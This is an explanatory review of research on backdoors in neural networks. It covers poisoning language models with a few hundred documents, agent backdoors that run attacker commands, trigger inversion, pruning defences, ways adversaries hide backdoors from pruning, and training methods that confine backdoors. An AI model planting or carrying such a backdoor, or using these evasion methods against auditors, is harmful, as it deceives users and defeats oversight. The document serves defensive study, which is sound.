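# Do sparse and modular neural networks make hidden backdoors easier to find or easier to hide?

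## Backdoors, sparsity and the auditor's four tasks

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Neural Cleanse*, which introduced an early system for detecting backdoors, Wang, Yao and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition network that works normally unless a specific symbol appears in the picture, in which case it labels any face as Bill Gates. The symbol is the trigger, and the wrong label is the payload, meaning what the model does when the trigger is present. In a language model, the trigger may be a word, an odd string of characters or a condition such as the date. The payload may be gibberish, an answer to a request the model would normally refuse, or a command that runs on the user's computer.

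Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger. An adversary wants a high attack success rate and also high clean accuracy, because a model that does badly in normal use attracts attention.

An auditor checking a model for backdoors must search millions or billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A backdoor confined to a small, separable part of those weights might be easier to find because it is distinct, but it could just as well be easier to hide, because normal use and testing may never activate weights that serve only the backdoor.

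### How a backdoor gets in

Data poisoning is the most common route to a backdoor in the published literature, according to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting backdoors. Developers train language models on text scraped from the public web, where anyone can post. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were too few. The adversary's job therefore did not get harder as the model and its training data grew, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

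The same team found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

Some adversaries have access to the finished model. They can fine-tune it on bad examples and post it online as an improved version, or edit the weights directly without training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that one editing method, BadEdit, needs only about 15 samples and that its backdoors keep working after later fine-tuning. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) examines whether a general-purpose language model can write such an edit from a plain-language instruction, with no poisoned data or further training. Reese's team also describes a rarer method, in which the malicious part is in the network's architecture and the weights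 may be unaltered.

The route determines whether the attacker chooses the backdoor's location. Someone who edits weights chooses which ones to change, while someone who poisons data controls only the examples, and training determines where in the network the behaviour ends up.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes poisoning attacks that degrade a model on all inputs from backdoor attacks, which affect only a small set of inputs. The first kind is easy to notice because it shows up in the model's routine accuracy figures. An auditor who tests a backdoored model only with ordinary questions, even a thousand of them, will see nothing unusual.

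In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text on which they trained a 4-billion-parameter model, then turned the model into an agent that runs commands in a terminal, using clean data for every later stage. The finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger. On a test set of ordinary requests, the rate was 0.0%. The team also ran standard benchmarks before the agent training. Poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% and an unpoisoned one 58.3%, a gap too small to show that poisoning affected the scores.

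Could a tester hit on the trigger by luck? Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three tokens, the word-pieces in which a language model reads text, and suppose the vocabulary holds 50,000 of them. The number of possible triggers is then

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

and a million different random guesses include the right one with probability

10⁶ / (1.25 × 10¹⁴) = 8 × 10⁻⁹,

or about 8 in a billion. At a million guesses a second, working through the whole list would take about four years. A one-token trigger would fall in a twentieth of a second at that speed. A four-token trigger would take some 200,000 years.

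Souly and colleagues also tried strings that resembled the trigger without matching it. Their models mostly behaved normally, so a tester guessing at triggers usually can't tell that a guess was close. Even a correct guess can fail to reveal the backdoor. With another trigger that Hu and colleagues planted, a rare string of characters, the agent issued the command within 32 tries on only 10.5% of prompts. A tester who tried that string once would probably have seen nothing.

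All this assumes blind guessing, and an auditor who holds the weights can do better. Trigger inversion means searching by optimization for an input pattern that forces a suspected payload. In the version by Wang and colleagues, the auditor takes each label that an image classifier can output and computes the smallest patch that pushes every other kind of image into that label. For an honest label the patch has to be large, because it must override whatever the picture really shows. For the label that a backdoor targets, a patch the size of the trigger is enough. Write δᵢ for the smallest change that sends all inputs to label i, t for the targeted label and |T| for the size of its trigger. Then

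δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ for every other label i,

and the auditor looks for one label whose δ is abnormally low.

The method relies on two properties of image classifiers. The possible payloads form a short list of labels, so the auditor can try them all, and pixel values vary smoothly, so the optimizer can improve its patch a little at a time. Language models lack both properties, since a payload could be almost anything the model can write and there are no intermediate values between tokens.

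### Four tasks that look like one

"Finding a backdoor" can mean several things. Wang's team set three goals: deciding whether a network has a backdoor, recovering the trigger, and making the backdoor harmless. Research on network structure adds a fourth, localization, which means identifying the components that carry the backdoor. Completing one of these tasks often leaves the others undone.

Detection means determining whether a model contains a backdoor. A statistical test on the weights may flag a model without revealing what triggers the backdoor. Detection is also easy to get wrong because, as Reese and colleagues point out, a network that keeps misclassifying one category may contain a trojan or may simply be badly trained.

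Recovering the trigger is more useful because it makes localization much easier. The auditor can run the model with and without the trigger and see which components respond. Wang's team used their reconstructed triggers this way to choose which neurons to delete. Working from neurons back to the trigger is harder, because an auditor who suspects a handful of neurons still does not know which of 10¹⁴ strings would activate them.

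Removal doesn't require any of the other three tasks, because a cautious buyer can treat every model as suspect and put it through a clean-up procedure. Reese's team notes that the procedure lowers accuracy on clean inputs somewhat, with no benefit if the model was sound and no guarantee of removing the backdoor if it was not. They regard complete removal as an unsolved problem.

These distinctions matter most when interpreting experiments. Researchers usually plant the backdoor themselves, so they know the trigger and can localize the backdoor far more easily than an auditor could. Their success shows that the backdoor has a specific location, but not that anyone could have found it without the trigger.

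### Three things called sparse

People use "sparse" for three different facts about a network.

- **Few nonzero weights.** Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are exactly zero. Developers produce it by pruning, which deletes weights from a trained network, or by training under a constraint that forces most weights to zero.
- **Few parts in use per token.** In a mixture of experts, a component called a router sends each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, has this design. Its weights need not be zero; most of them just sit out any given token.
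- **Few components behind one behaviour.** An ordinary dense network uses all its weights on every input, yet one particular behaviour may depend on only a few of its components. Nobody has to design this. It may simply be how training turned out.

At 90% weight sparsity, a network with a million weights keeps 100,000, and every input passes through all of them. If the million weights are instead divided equally among 50 experts, with two active at a time, each token uses 40,000 weights, though a long and varied document may use all million. If the network is left dense, every token uses all million weights, but switching off a few hundred could still remove one behaviour and leave the rest intact.

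A mixture of experts has parts that some inputs never reach, and an adversary could put a backdoor there. A pruned network does not have such parts in the same sense, and it has fewer places overall to put a backdoor.

### Modules, circuits and ablation

A module is a group of components that interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest of the network. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) measures how well a network divides into modules. The evidence that deleting weights produces modules is mixed. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) pruned small networks to 90% sparsity and compared each with 320 random shufflings of its own weights. The pruned networks often divided into modules more cleanly than all of their shufflings. But five of the ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, divided less cleanly than all of their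 shufflings, and the paper describes the trained networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes a small example in a two-layer model made up only of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also records that B came just before. A head in the second layer, at the final B, picks out the position whose record matches B. That position holds C, so the model predicts C.

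Those two heads and the link between them form the circuit. Researchers confirm such a finding by ablation, which means switching a component off to see which behaviour is lost. Switching off either head here stops the model from continuing the repeated pattern. The pair is not necessarily a module, because either head may also serve other parts of a larger network.

Suppose an adversary has trained this small model to output D whenever Z appears. If a third head alone produces that output, an auditor can remove the backdoor by ablating that head without affecting pattern-copying. If the second-layer head from the copying circuit produces it, any ablation that removes the backdoor also damages pattern-copying.

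Circuits are harder to identify in large models. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variance, and components outside the circuit may take over part of its work. An auditor also can't assume that components that are active together form a circuit. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) tested this assumption by ablation. It failed in mixture-of-experts models, even after the inputs had been sorted by the route they took through the model. Removing the supposed circuit improved the model's predictions, whereas removing a real one should make them worse.

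### What the auditor holds

How hard the four tasks are depends heavily on what the auditor has to work with.

| The auditor holds | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| The weights | Statistical tests on the weights, trigger inversion, ablation |
| A reference model: a trusted version from before any tampering | Comparing the two versions to see what changed |
| The training data | Searching for the poisoned examples themselves |
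| A known trigger | Comparing triggered and untriggered runs to localize the backdoor |

Someone who can only send prompts to a model over the internet has none of these and can only guess. Wang's team assumed a defender who has the weights and some correctly labelled test images, but not the trigger. That is roughly the position of an organization that downloads a model from a third party, often with little or no access to the training data. A reference model may also be unavailable. If the model was poisoned during its first round of training, no clean earlier version of the trained model exists.

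### Two hypotheses

If structure helps the auditor, the auditor can distinguish the backdoor from the rest of the network and remove it. Some components should then be active only when the trigger is present. Ablating them should reduce the attack success rate to nearly zero without changing clean accuracy. Detection and removal should also get easier as networks become sparser or more modular.

If structure helps the adversary, the backdoor sits in parts of the model that ordinary inputs never exercise, so tests on those inputs miss it. A backdoored model should be indistinguishable from a clean one on benchmarks, as Hu's team found. Removing the backdoor's components should barely change the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, so ablation would make them look useless rather than dangerous. Further training on clean data should leave the backdoor in place, because training corrects weights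 according to their effect on the model's errors, and the backdoor's weights have no effect on that data. Barez's team offers much the same explanation for why safety training failed to remove planted misbehaviour from the language models known as sleeper agents.

The evidence on that last prediction is mixed. In the agent that Hu's team built, the attack success rate barely changed over three successive stages of clean training (92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7%). Souly's team studied a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Continued training on clean text did slowly weaken this backdoor, so it must have changed at least some of the weights involved. Neither result shows where in the network the backdoor was. A backdoor could also be hard to remove because it is spread across components that do ordinary work, rather than because it is separate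 from them.

The two hypotheses can also both be true. If a backdoor occupies its own part of the network, an auditor who knows the trigger can see that normally idle part switch on, while an auditor who doesn't know the trigger sees only one of many idle parts. That second auditor can still delete every part that ordinary inputs leave idle, but whether this crude method works depends on whether the adversary anticipated it.

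## Image classifiers whose backdoor outlasts pruning

One of the earliest defences against backdoors was to delete neurons that ordinary inputs leave inactive. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on an earlier observation that inputs containing the trigger activate neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. The defender has the network and some clean test inputs but doesn't know the trigger. They record each neuron's average activation on the clean inputs, then delete neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.

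The team tested this on three backdoored networks: a face recognizer triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a spoken-digit recognizer triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign reader triggered by a Post-it note. They pruned only the last convolutional layer, the last layer that scans the input for local patterns. At first nothing changed, because the least active neurons, which were pruned first, responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. The attack success rate dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. Clean accuracy held through that drop, so most of the layer's neurons were not needed for it.

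When the team stopped pruning at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign figure is inflated because the team counted any misreading of a sign with a note on it as a successful attack.

But Liu and colleagues also showed that an adversary who expects pruning can put normal and backdoor behaviour on the same neurons. When they pruned the face recognizer attacked this way, its accuracy on clean images fell below 23% before the attack began to fail.

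The paper's remedy, fine-pruning, is to prune the network first and then fine-tune it on clean data. Fine-tuning alone left the original speech backdoor with a 43.5% success rate because it did not change the idle neurons the backdoor used. An attacker can escape pruning by making the backdoor share neurons with ordinary work, but fine-tuning then changes those neurons. Fine-pruning cut the speech backdoor's success rate to 2% in its original form and 0% in its shared form, though the traffic-sign backdoors still succeeded 29% and 37% of the time.

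Wang and colleagues, who built Neural Cleanse, found that accuracy fell rapidly when they applied the pruning defence to their own traffic-sign classifier.

### From quiet neurons to sensitive ones

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, chose neurons to prune by their sensitivity to small changes in weights and bias, rather than by their inactivity on clean images. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias (the constant it adds to its input) by 1 + ξ. They kept δ and ξ between −ε and ε, for a small ε, and chose them to make the network's error on clean images as large as possible. Backdoored networks broke down under smaller changes than a clean one did. Most of the misclassified images were assigned the backdoor's target label, although none contained the trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to backdoor neurons staying near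 zero on clean images, where a slight increase in a neuron's weights and bias can be enough to activate it.

To use this to repair a network, they gave every neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusted the masks until the network stayed accurate both with and without the perturbation. They then deleted neurons whose mask value ended below 0.2. ResNet-18, the image classifier they used, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 clean images were enough to set the masks.

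Wu and Wang used 500 images to choose which neurons to delete from CIFAR-10 classifiers. Across six backdoors, this cut the attack success rate by an average of 96.4 percentage points and clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Fine-pruning with the same images left one of the six, which blends a random pattern into the whole picture, with a 65.4% success rate. Wu and Wang cut that rate to 0.46% by deleting 233 neurons, just under 5% of the total. In a small digit classifier, deleting only two neurons, both in the second layer, cut the attack success rate to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. Deleting 150 neurons from a later layer resulted in a higher attack success rate and lower clean accuracy.

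That is good evidence that some backdoors are concentrated in a few neurons. But with a large perturbation budget and ten optimization steps instead of one, the criterion marked so many neurons as sensitive that the blended backdoor survived at 31.3%. Like the method from Liu's team, Wu and Wang's works only if the backdoor occupies neurons that the network can otherwise spare.

### Pruning everything except the backdoor

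In *Quarantine* (2022), Chen and colleagues instead pruned away the network's ability to classify ordinary images and kept the backdoor, so that they could examine it on its own.

The researchers used iterative magnitude pruning. The auditor trains the network, deletes the fifth of its weights closest to zero, resets the rest to their early values, then trains again and repeats the process. The procedure comes from research on "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that can learn a task about as well as the full network. Here the training data is the poisoned set, so the remaining weights are trained on both ordinary and triggered images in every round.

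The team pruned one CIFAR-10 classifier until 0.05% of its weights remained. At a fifth per round, that takes 34 rounds:

0.8³⁴ ≈ 0.0005

The classifier was a ResNet-20, a small design that has 0.27 million parameters according to *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), the paper that introduced it. The number of surviving weights is therefore about

270,000 × 0.0005 = 135.

With those 135 weights, clean accuracy was 11.38%, close to the 10% that guessing gives with ten classes. The attack success rate was 94.49%.

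These two figures don't show that the surviving weights respond to a trigger. A broken network that gave every picture the target label would also score 10% on clean images and have a 100% attack success rate. Showing that the weights do respond would require recovering a working trigger from them.

First, though, the auditor has to know when to stop pruning. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so Chen's team used a substitute that they called the Trojan score. At each level of pruning, they took the pruned network's weights θ and trained a copy for k more steps, which gave slightly different weights θₖ. They then mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the error E of each mixture. The score is the error barrier between the two networks, or how far the worst mixture rises above the average of the two ends:

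S = max E(αθ + (1 − α)θₖ) − ½[E(θ) + E(θₖ)], for α between 0 and 1.

If the two networks have error rates of 40% and 44%, which average 42%, and the worst mixture has 60%, then S is 60 − 42 = 18 points. A high score means that a little extra training moved the network to a different solution, with worse networks in between. Among the heavily pruned networks, the one with the highest score also kept the highest attack success rate, so the team chose it for the next step. They observed this link in their experiments, and it doesn't follow from the formula, which includes neither the trigger nor the target label.

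### Recovering the trigger

The next step is trigger inversion, the search for the smallest patch that forces each label. In Neural Cleanse that search has two unknowns. The pattern Δ gives the patch's colours, and the mask m says how far the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Applying them to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

For each label y, the optimizer looks for the m and Δ that minimize

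loss(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f is the network, the loss measures how far its answer is from y, and |m| is the total size of the mask. The number λ sets the price of a larger patch. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the patch still sent more than 99% of the images to y. Because the mask can take values between 0 and 1, the optimizer can fade out unnecessary pixels gradually.

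To decide whether any of the resulting patches was suspiciously small, Wang's team used an anomaly index,

|size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a patch's size from the median. Suppose the median size is 100, the MAD is 15 and one label needs a patch of only 12. Its index is 88 / 22.2, or about 4. The team flagged any small patch with an index above 2.

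All six backdoored networks scored above 3, and the clean versions all scored below 2. The method also sometimes wrongly flagged labels, including 23 of the 1,283 in a face recognizer. A full search of that network took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor.

The recovered patches worked on more than 97.5% of images, but they were not always copies of the original trigger. In one face recognizer, the trigger had a size of 3,481, while the recovered patch had a size of 311 and sat elsewhere in the picture, yet activated the same backdoor. Such a patch may be good enough for an auditor who wants to remove the backdoor, but it is poor evidence of what the adversary planted.

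A search on a full network can also find small changes that push pictures towards a label for reasons unrelated to any backdoor. A network pruned down to its backdoor should have fewer of these. When Chen's team ran the search on their pruned networks, the recovered triggers succeeded 91.2%, 99.6% and 99.8% of the time for the three kinds of trigger they tested. Triggers recovered from the unpruned networks succeeded 71.4%, 48.0% and 9.6% of the time, and the last figure is about what guessing among ten labels would give.

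The gap is large, but the baseline looks weak compared with the 97.5% that Wang's team achieved on their own unpruned networks. Those networks and triggers were different, and the tables in *Quarantine* label the baseline TABOR, a variant of the Neural Cleanse search. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the choice of baseline.

### Why pruning can remove a backdoor or preserve it

Liu's team removed a backdoor by pruning, but when Chen's team pruned much more heavily, the backdoor outlasted almost everything else in the network. The results are compatible because the two teams used different kinds of pruning.

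| Method | What it deletes | What it deletes first | Data it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Whole neurons in one layer | The least active on clean inputs | Clean |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | Whole neurons in any layer | The most sensitive to small changes in their weights | Clean |
| Iterative magnitude pruning | Single weights | The closest to zero | The poisoned training set |

Suppose one neuron responds only to the trigger and has a few large weights, and another helps recognize cats through a hundred small ones. On clean images, only the cat neuron is active. Fine-pruning removes the least active neurons first, so it deletes the trigger neuron. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights first, regardless of activity, so it starts with the cat neuron's. A backdoor made of a few strong, usually idle connections would therefore be removed by fine-pruning but survive magnitude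 pruning.

The training data matters as much as the pruning criterion. After each cut, iterative magnitude pruning trains the network on data that still contains the poisoned examples, so the network can relearn the backdoor with its remaining weights. Linking one fixed patch to one label is much simpler than telling ten kinds of object apart, so it makes sense that 135 weights are enough for the backdoor but too few to classify the objects.

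This limits what Quarantine shows about location, because the surviving weights may not be the ones that carried the backdoor in the network the auditor received. The experiment does establish that a backdoor of this kind needs only a very small part of a network, but that is a weaker claim than showing where the backdoor was.

Not all backdoors consist of idle connections. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example keeps its correct label, on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Pruning quiet neurons left the attack success rate unchanged in three of the tests, and the larger drops in other tests were within or close to the variation between runs. The paper attributes this to the network learning the trigger with neurons it already used for clean examples, which left no dormant neurons to delete.

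The paper did not test fine-tuning after pruning but predicted that it would restore accuracy rather than remove the backdoor. Results on ordinary image classifiers suggest otherwise. In Wu and Wang's experiments, fine-tuning on 500 clean images at the higher of two learning rates cut the success rates of two clean-label backdoors from over 94% to about 1% or less, and lowered clean accuracy by five to six points. Sharing neurons gave those backdoors little protection against retraining, much as Liu's team had found.

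### What the method asks of the auditor

*Quarantine* needs no clean data, an advantage over the two earlier defences, but it does need the poisoned training set, which the auditor of a downloaded model rarely has. Its 34 rounds of pruning also require 34 further training runs, which is feasible for a network with 270,000 weights but not for a large language model.

The method also made mistakes on the small networks it was designed for, failing in two of ten runs on clean networks and three of ten with a clean-label backdoor. Ten runs are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but a false-alarm rate near two in ten would be a serious problem for someone screening many models, most of them clean.

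The shape of the trigger also matters. The WaNet attack's trigger is a slight warping of the whole picture, and Chen's team could handle it only with the attack's added training noise switched off. Trigger inversion has the same weakness, even without pruning. Wang, Mei and colleagues observe in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing searches assume a fixed pattern of pixels and miss triggers such as a change in the picture's style. Their method, FeatureRE, also searches the network's internal features, and they report an average detection accuracy of 93%. However, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) found that Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and a third detector had a mean advantage of only 0.12 over guessing against a sparse backdoor written into the weights.

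### Larger models and language

Language models have no fixed list of labels, which hampers trigger inversion and, according to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), also hampers neuron pruning.

Even where labels exist, the results on text are modest. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) pruned attention heads in BERT, an older language model that they used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. An unusual sentence structure triggered the backdoor, making the model label negative reviews as positive. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still mislabelled 41.73% of negative reviews. The best of six pruning methods reduced this to 31.71%, only slightly better than the 33.35% reached by fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning. Against a second backdoor, triggered by a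 change of writing style, the two approaches were almost level, at 28.11% and 28.22%.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test on large models using *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They expected backdoors to be more localized than general ability, and therefore to disappear first under pruning. They tried five pruning methods, including deleting whole attention heads, whole MLP layers (which process each token separately) and individual small weights. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

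One kind of backdoor made models answer harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. When the team removed half of the attention heads, the average attack success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, and when they removed half of the MLP layers, it fell to 7%. The models kept about three-quarters of their MMLU score. The backdoor therefore faded faster than general ability, the opposite of the result in Quarantine. However, the starting rate of 21% was low, so many of these backdoors were weak before pruning.

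A second kind of backdoor made the model's answers strongly negative in tone. At 50% pruning, the attack success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to about 44%. At 90% pruning, MMLU accuracy was 24%, no better than guessing, and the attack success rate rose to between 61% and 81%.

This looks like *Quarantine*'s result in a larger model, with the backdoor outlasting the model's other abilities. It raises the same doubt as the 135-weight classifier. A language model that has lost nine-tenths of its weights may produce damaged text whatever the prompt, and the language model that judged the answers could have scored that text as negative. The attack success rate on untriggered prompts at the same level of pruning would show whether the trigger was still responsible. Unlike Chen's team, Hughes and colleagues did not retrain on poisoned data between rounds of pruning,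 so their results neither repeat nor refute his team's. They do show that the payload affects how a backdoor responds to pruning. A general rule that backdoors are sparser than ordinary abilities does not fit both cases, even though *SafeSeek* (2026) reports very sparse backdoor circuits in two 8-billion-parameter models.

Recovering the trigger was harder still. In the unpruned ToxScreen models, three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger and instead converged on generic strings that made the model misbehave without activating the backdoor. The team had more success with a cruder method, in which they tested the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens one at a time and ranked them by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 test configurations. But the team had put the trigger on the list themselves and tested every candidate in the position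 that would activate the backdoor. An auditor facing a longer trigger could not count on having it among the candidates or on knowing where to place it.

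## Training methods that confine a backdoor to a replaceable part

An auditor who prunes a finished network must find the neurons that carry the backdoor. A developer still training the network can avoid that search by making any backdoor form in one small part and then replacing that part. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) did this with image classifiers in *Trap and Replace*. They assumed that the developer has training images from untrusted sources, doesn't know which ones an attacker has poisoned, and also has a small set of clean images.

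### Trapping the backdoor in the last layers

The team divided each network into a stem, which contains most of the layers, and a small classification head, which turns the stem's output into a label. On CIFAR-10 the stem had eleven layers and the head three. During training they attached a second head to the stem and trained it to redraw the original picture from the stem's output. The whole network learned to minimize

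classification error + λ × reconstruction error,

where λ sets how much the redrawing counts.

The redrawing task works because a backdoor in the stem discards information needed to redraw the picture. Suppose the trigger makes the network classify any picture as an airplane. In an ordinary backdoored network, the stem's output for a car with the trigger resembles its output for an airplane, which would make it difficult for later layers to reconstruct the car. Training to reduce the reconstruction error therefore pushes the stem to preserve information about the car. The classification head's output isn't used for redrawing, so the head can still learn the shortcut from the trigger to "airplane". In the team's plots of the stem's outputs, triggered cars fell among the airplanes without the redrawing task and among the other cars with it.

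The team then discarded both heads, froze the stem and trained a new classification head from random weights on only the clean images. Because the trigger is part of the image, the stem's output may still carry traces of it, but the new head is never trained on those traces paired with the wrong label.

They tested ten attacks, including visible patches, faint noise and two clean-label attacks, and poisoned 10% of the training images each time. The clean set was 5% the size of the training set, or 10% for ImageNet-12, a set of larger photographs in twelve classes. The averages were as follows.

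| Dataset | Attacks | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, Trap and Replace | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, Trap and Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98% | 4.8% | 89% | 82.9% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 9 | 97.9% | 1.4% | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-12 | 4 | 96.2% | 6.2% | 74.5% | 72.0% |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about six points, which is a lot for a developer with no particular reason to suspect an attack. In the same tests, attacks still succeeded on average 12.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 22.0% on traffic signs after Wu and Wang's neuron pruning, although a team may not tune a competitor's method as carefully as its own.

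Both steps were necessary. When the team replaced the head but left out the redrawing task, one faint-noise backdoor still succeeded 99.99% of the time and a watermark backdoor 52%. With both steps, the rates were 0.7% and 12%. These backdoors had therefore reached the early layers in an ordinary network.

The defence also depended on the size of the head. With a one-layer head, all four backdoors the team tried survived at 96% or more, apparently because a head that small could not hold them. With a five-layer head, the defence worked, but clean accuracy fell to between 74% and 77% because there were too few clean images to retrain that much of the network.

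### A trap near the input

For language models, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, put the trap at the other end. They found that the lowest layers of RoBERTa, an older language model, carry enough information to recognize a trigger but too little to judge whether a film review is positive. So they attached a small extra classifier, the honeypot, to the first layer and trained it alongside the main one. For each training example x they computed

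W(x) = honeypot's error on x / main classifier's recent average error.

A poisoned example on which the honeypot's error is 0.05 and the main classifier's is 1 has a W of 0.05. A clean example on which their errors are equal has a W of 1. Training gives little or no weight to examples whose W is below a threshold, so the main classifier hardly learns from the poisoned ones. The developer discards the honeypot after training. Against triggers made of a sentence structure or a writing style, the honeypot reduced the attack success rate to about 20%, compared with about 60% for the best earlier defence. Unlike Trap and Replace, the method needs no clean data.

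One backdoor ended up in the last layers and the other in a module on the first layer. A backdoor's location therefore depends at least partly on where training makes it easy to learn, so backdoors may not all occupy the same layers.

Both traps rely on the backdoor being easier to learn than the ordinary task. This was true for the triggers in these experiments, but it may not be true for a trigger that depends on meaning, such as any mention of events after a certain date, because the lowest layers of a language model may be unable to recognize it.

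### Choosing where a network learns

Gradient routing uses labels instead of ease of learning. Networks learn by backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards, calculating how much a change in each component would alter that error. This quantity is the gradient, and training adjusts the weights according to it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, put a mask on the connections that the calculation passes through. For training example i, the gradient g at a component v is

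gᵢ(v) = Σ αᵢ(v,u) · gᵢ(u) · ∂u/∂v,

summed over every component u that v feeds into. Here ∂u/∂v is the effect of v on u, and α is the mask. If v feeds two components that contribute 0.3 and 0.5, its ordinary gradient is 0.8. Setting the first mask to 0 leaves 0.5, and setting both to 0 means that v learns nothing from this example. The masks change only the learning, and the network still uses all its components to produce an answer.

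To remove a topic, the team added spare neurons to a model, directed the learning from examples on that topic into them, and deleted them after training. In a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the topic covered any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When the team labelled only some of those stories, deleting the spare neurons removed more of the topic than data filtering (training a fresh model without the labelled stories), but performance on the other stories was worse.

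Filtering fails here because the whole network still learns from the unlabelled stories. Under gradient routing, these stories also update the whole network, but much of what it learns from them seems to end up in the spare neurons. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In their explanation, the labelled stories create useful features in the spare neurons, those features then help predict similar unlabelled stories, and this leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct.

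They also tried to remove virology from a 0.7-billion-parameter model by routing just 20 tokens, among them "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 1.69 on virology text and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary text. The team then fine-tuned the model briefly on ordinary text and retrained it on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge came back. The remaining increases in loss were 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on ordinary text, a selective but small effect.

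### Later versions and missing labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, masked the weight updates directly, because the original version let labelled examples change some weights outside the chosen region. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The team calls the ratio leakage:

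965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

Leakage under filtering is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every token the filter misses. With up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02. It was lower in larger models, though the largest was tiny by current standards.

The team also measured gradients for unlabelled text with the masks off. Spanish text mainly updated the Spanish region, which is the most direct evidence for absorption. In a separate 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, they removed biology knowledge and then taught it again. This took 350 training steps, as many as for a model that had never seen articles on biology or its neighbouring sciences. When they instead used a standard unlearning method to suppress biology knowledge after training, the model recovered it in 50 steps.

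Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with a separate removable module for each of four specialist topics. When they labelled only half the training data of an 800-million-parameter model and then removed its modules, it was about as good at those topics as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained with filtering instead was about as good as an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

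None of these gradient-routing experiments used a planted backdoor. They removed knowledge of a subject or a language. A model uses that kind of knowledge on many different inputs, whereas a backdoor links one narrow condition to one payload.

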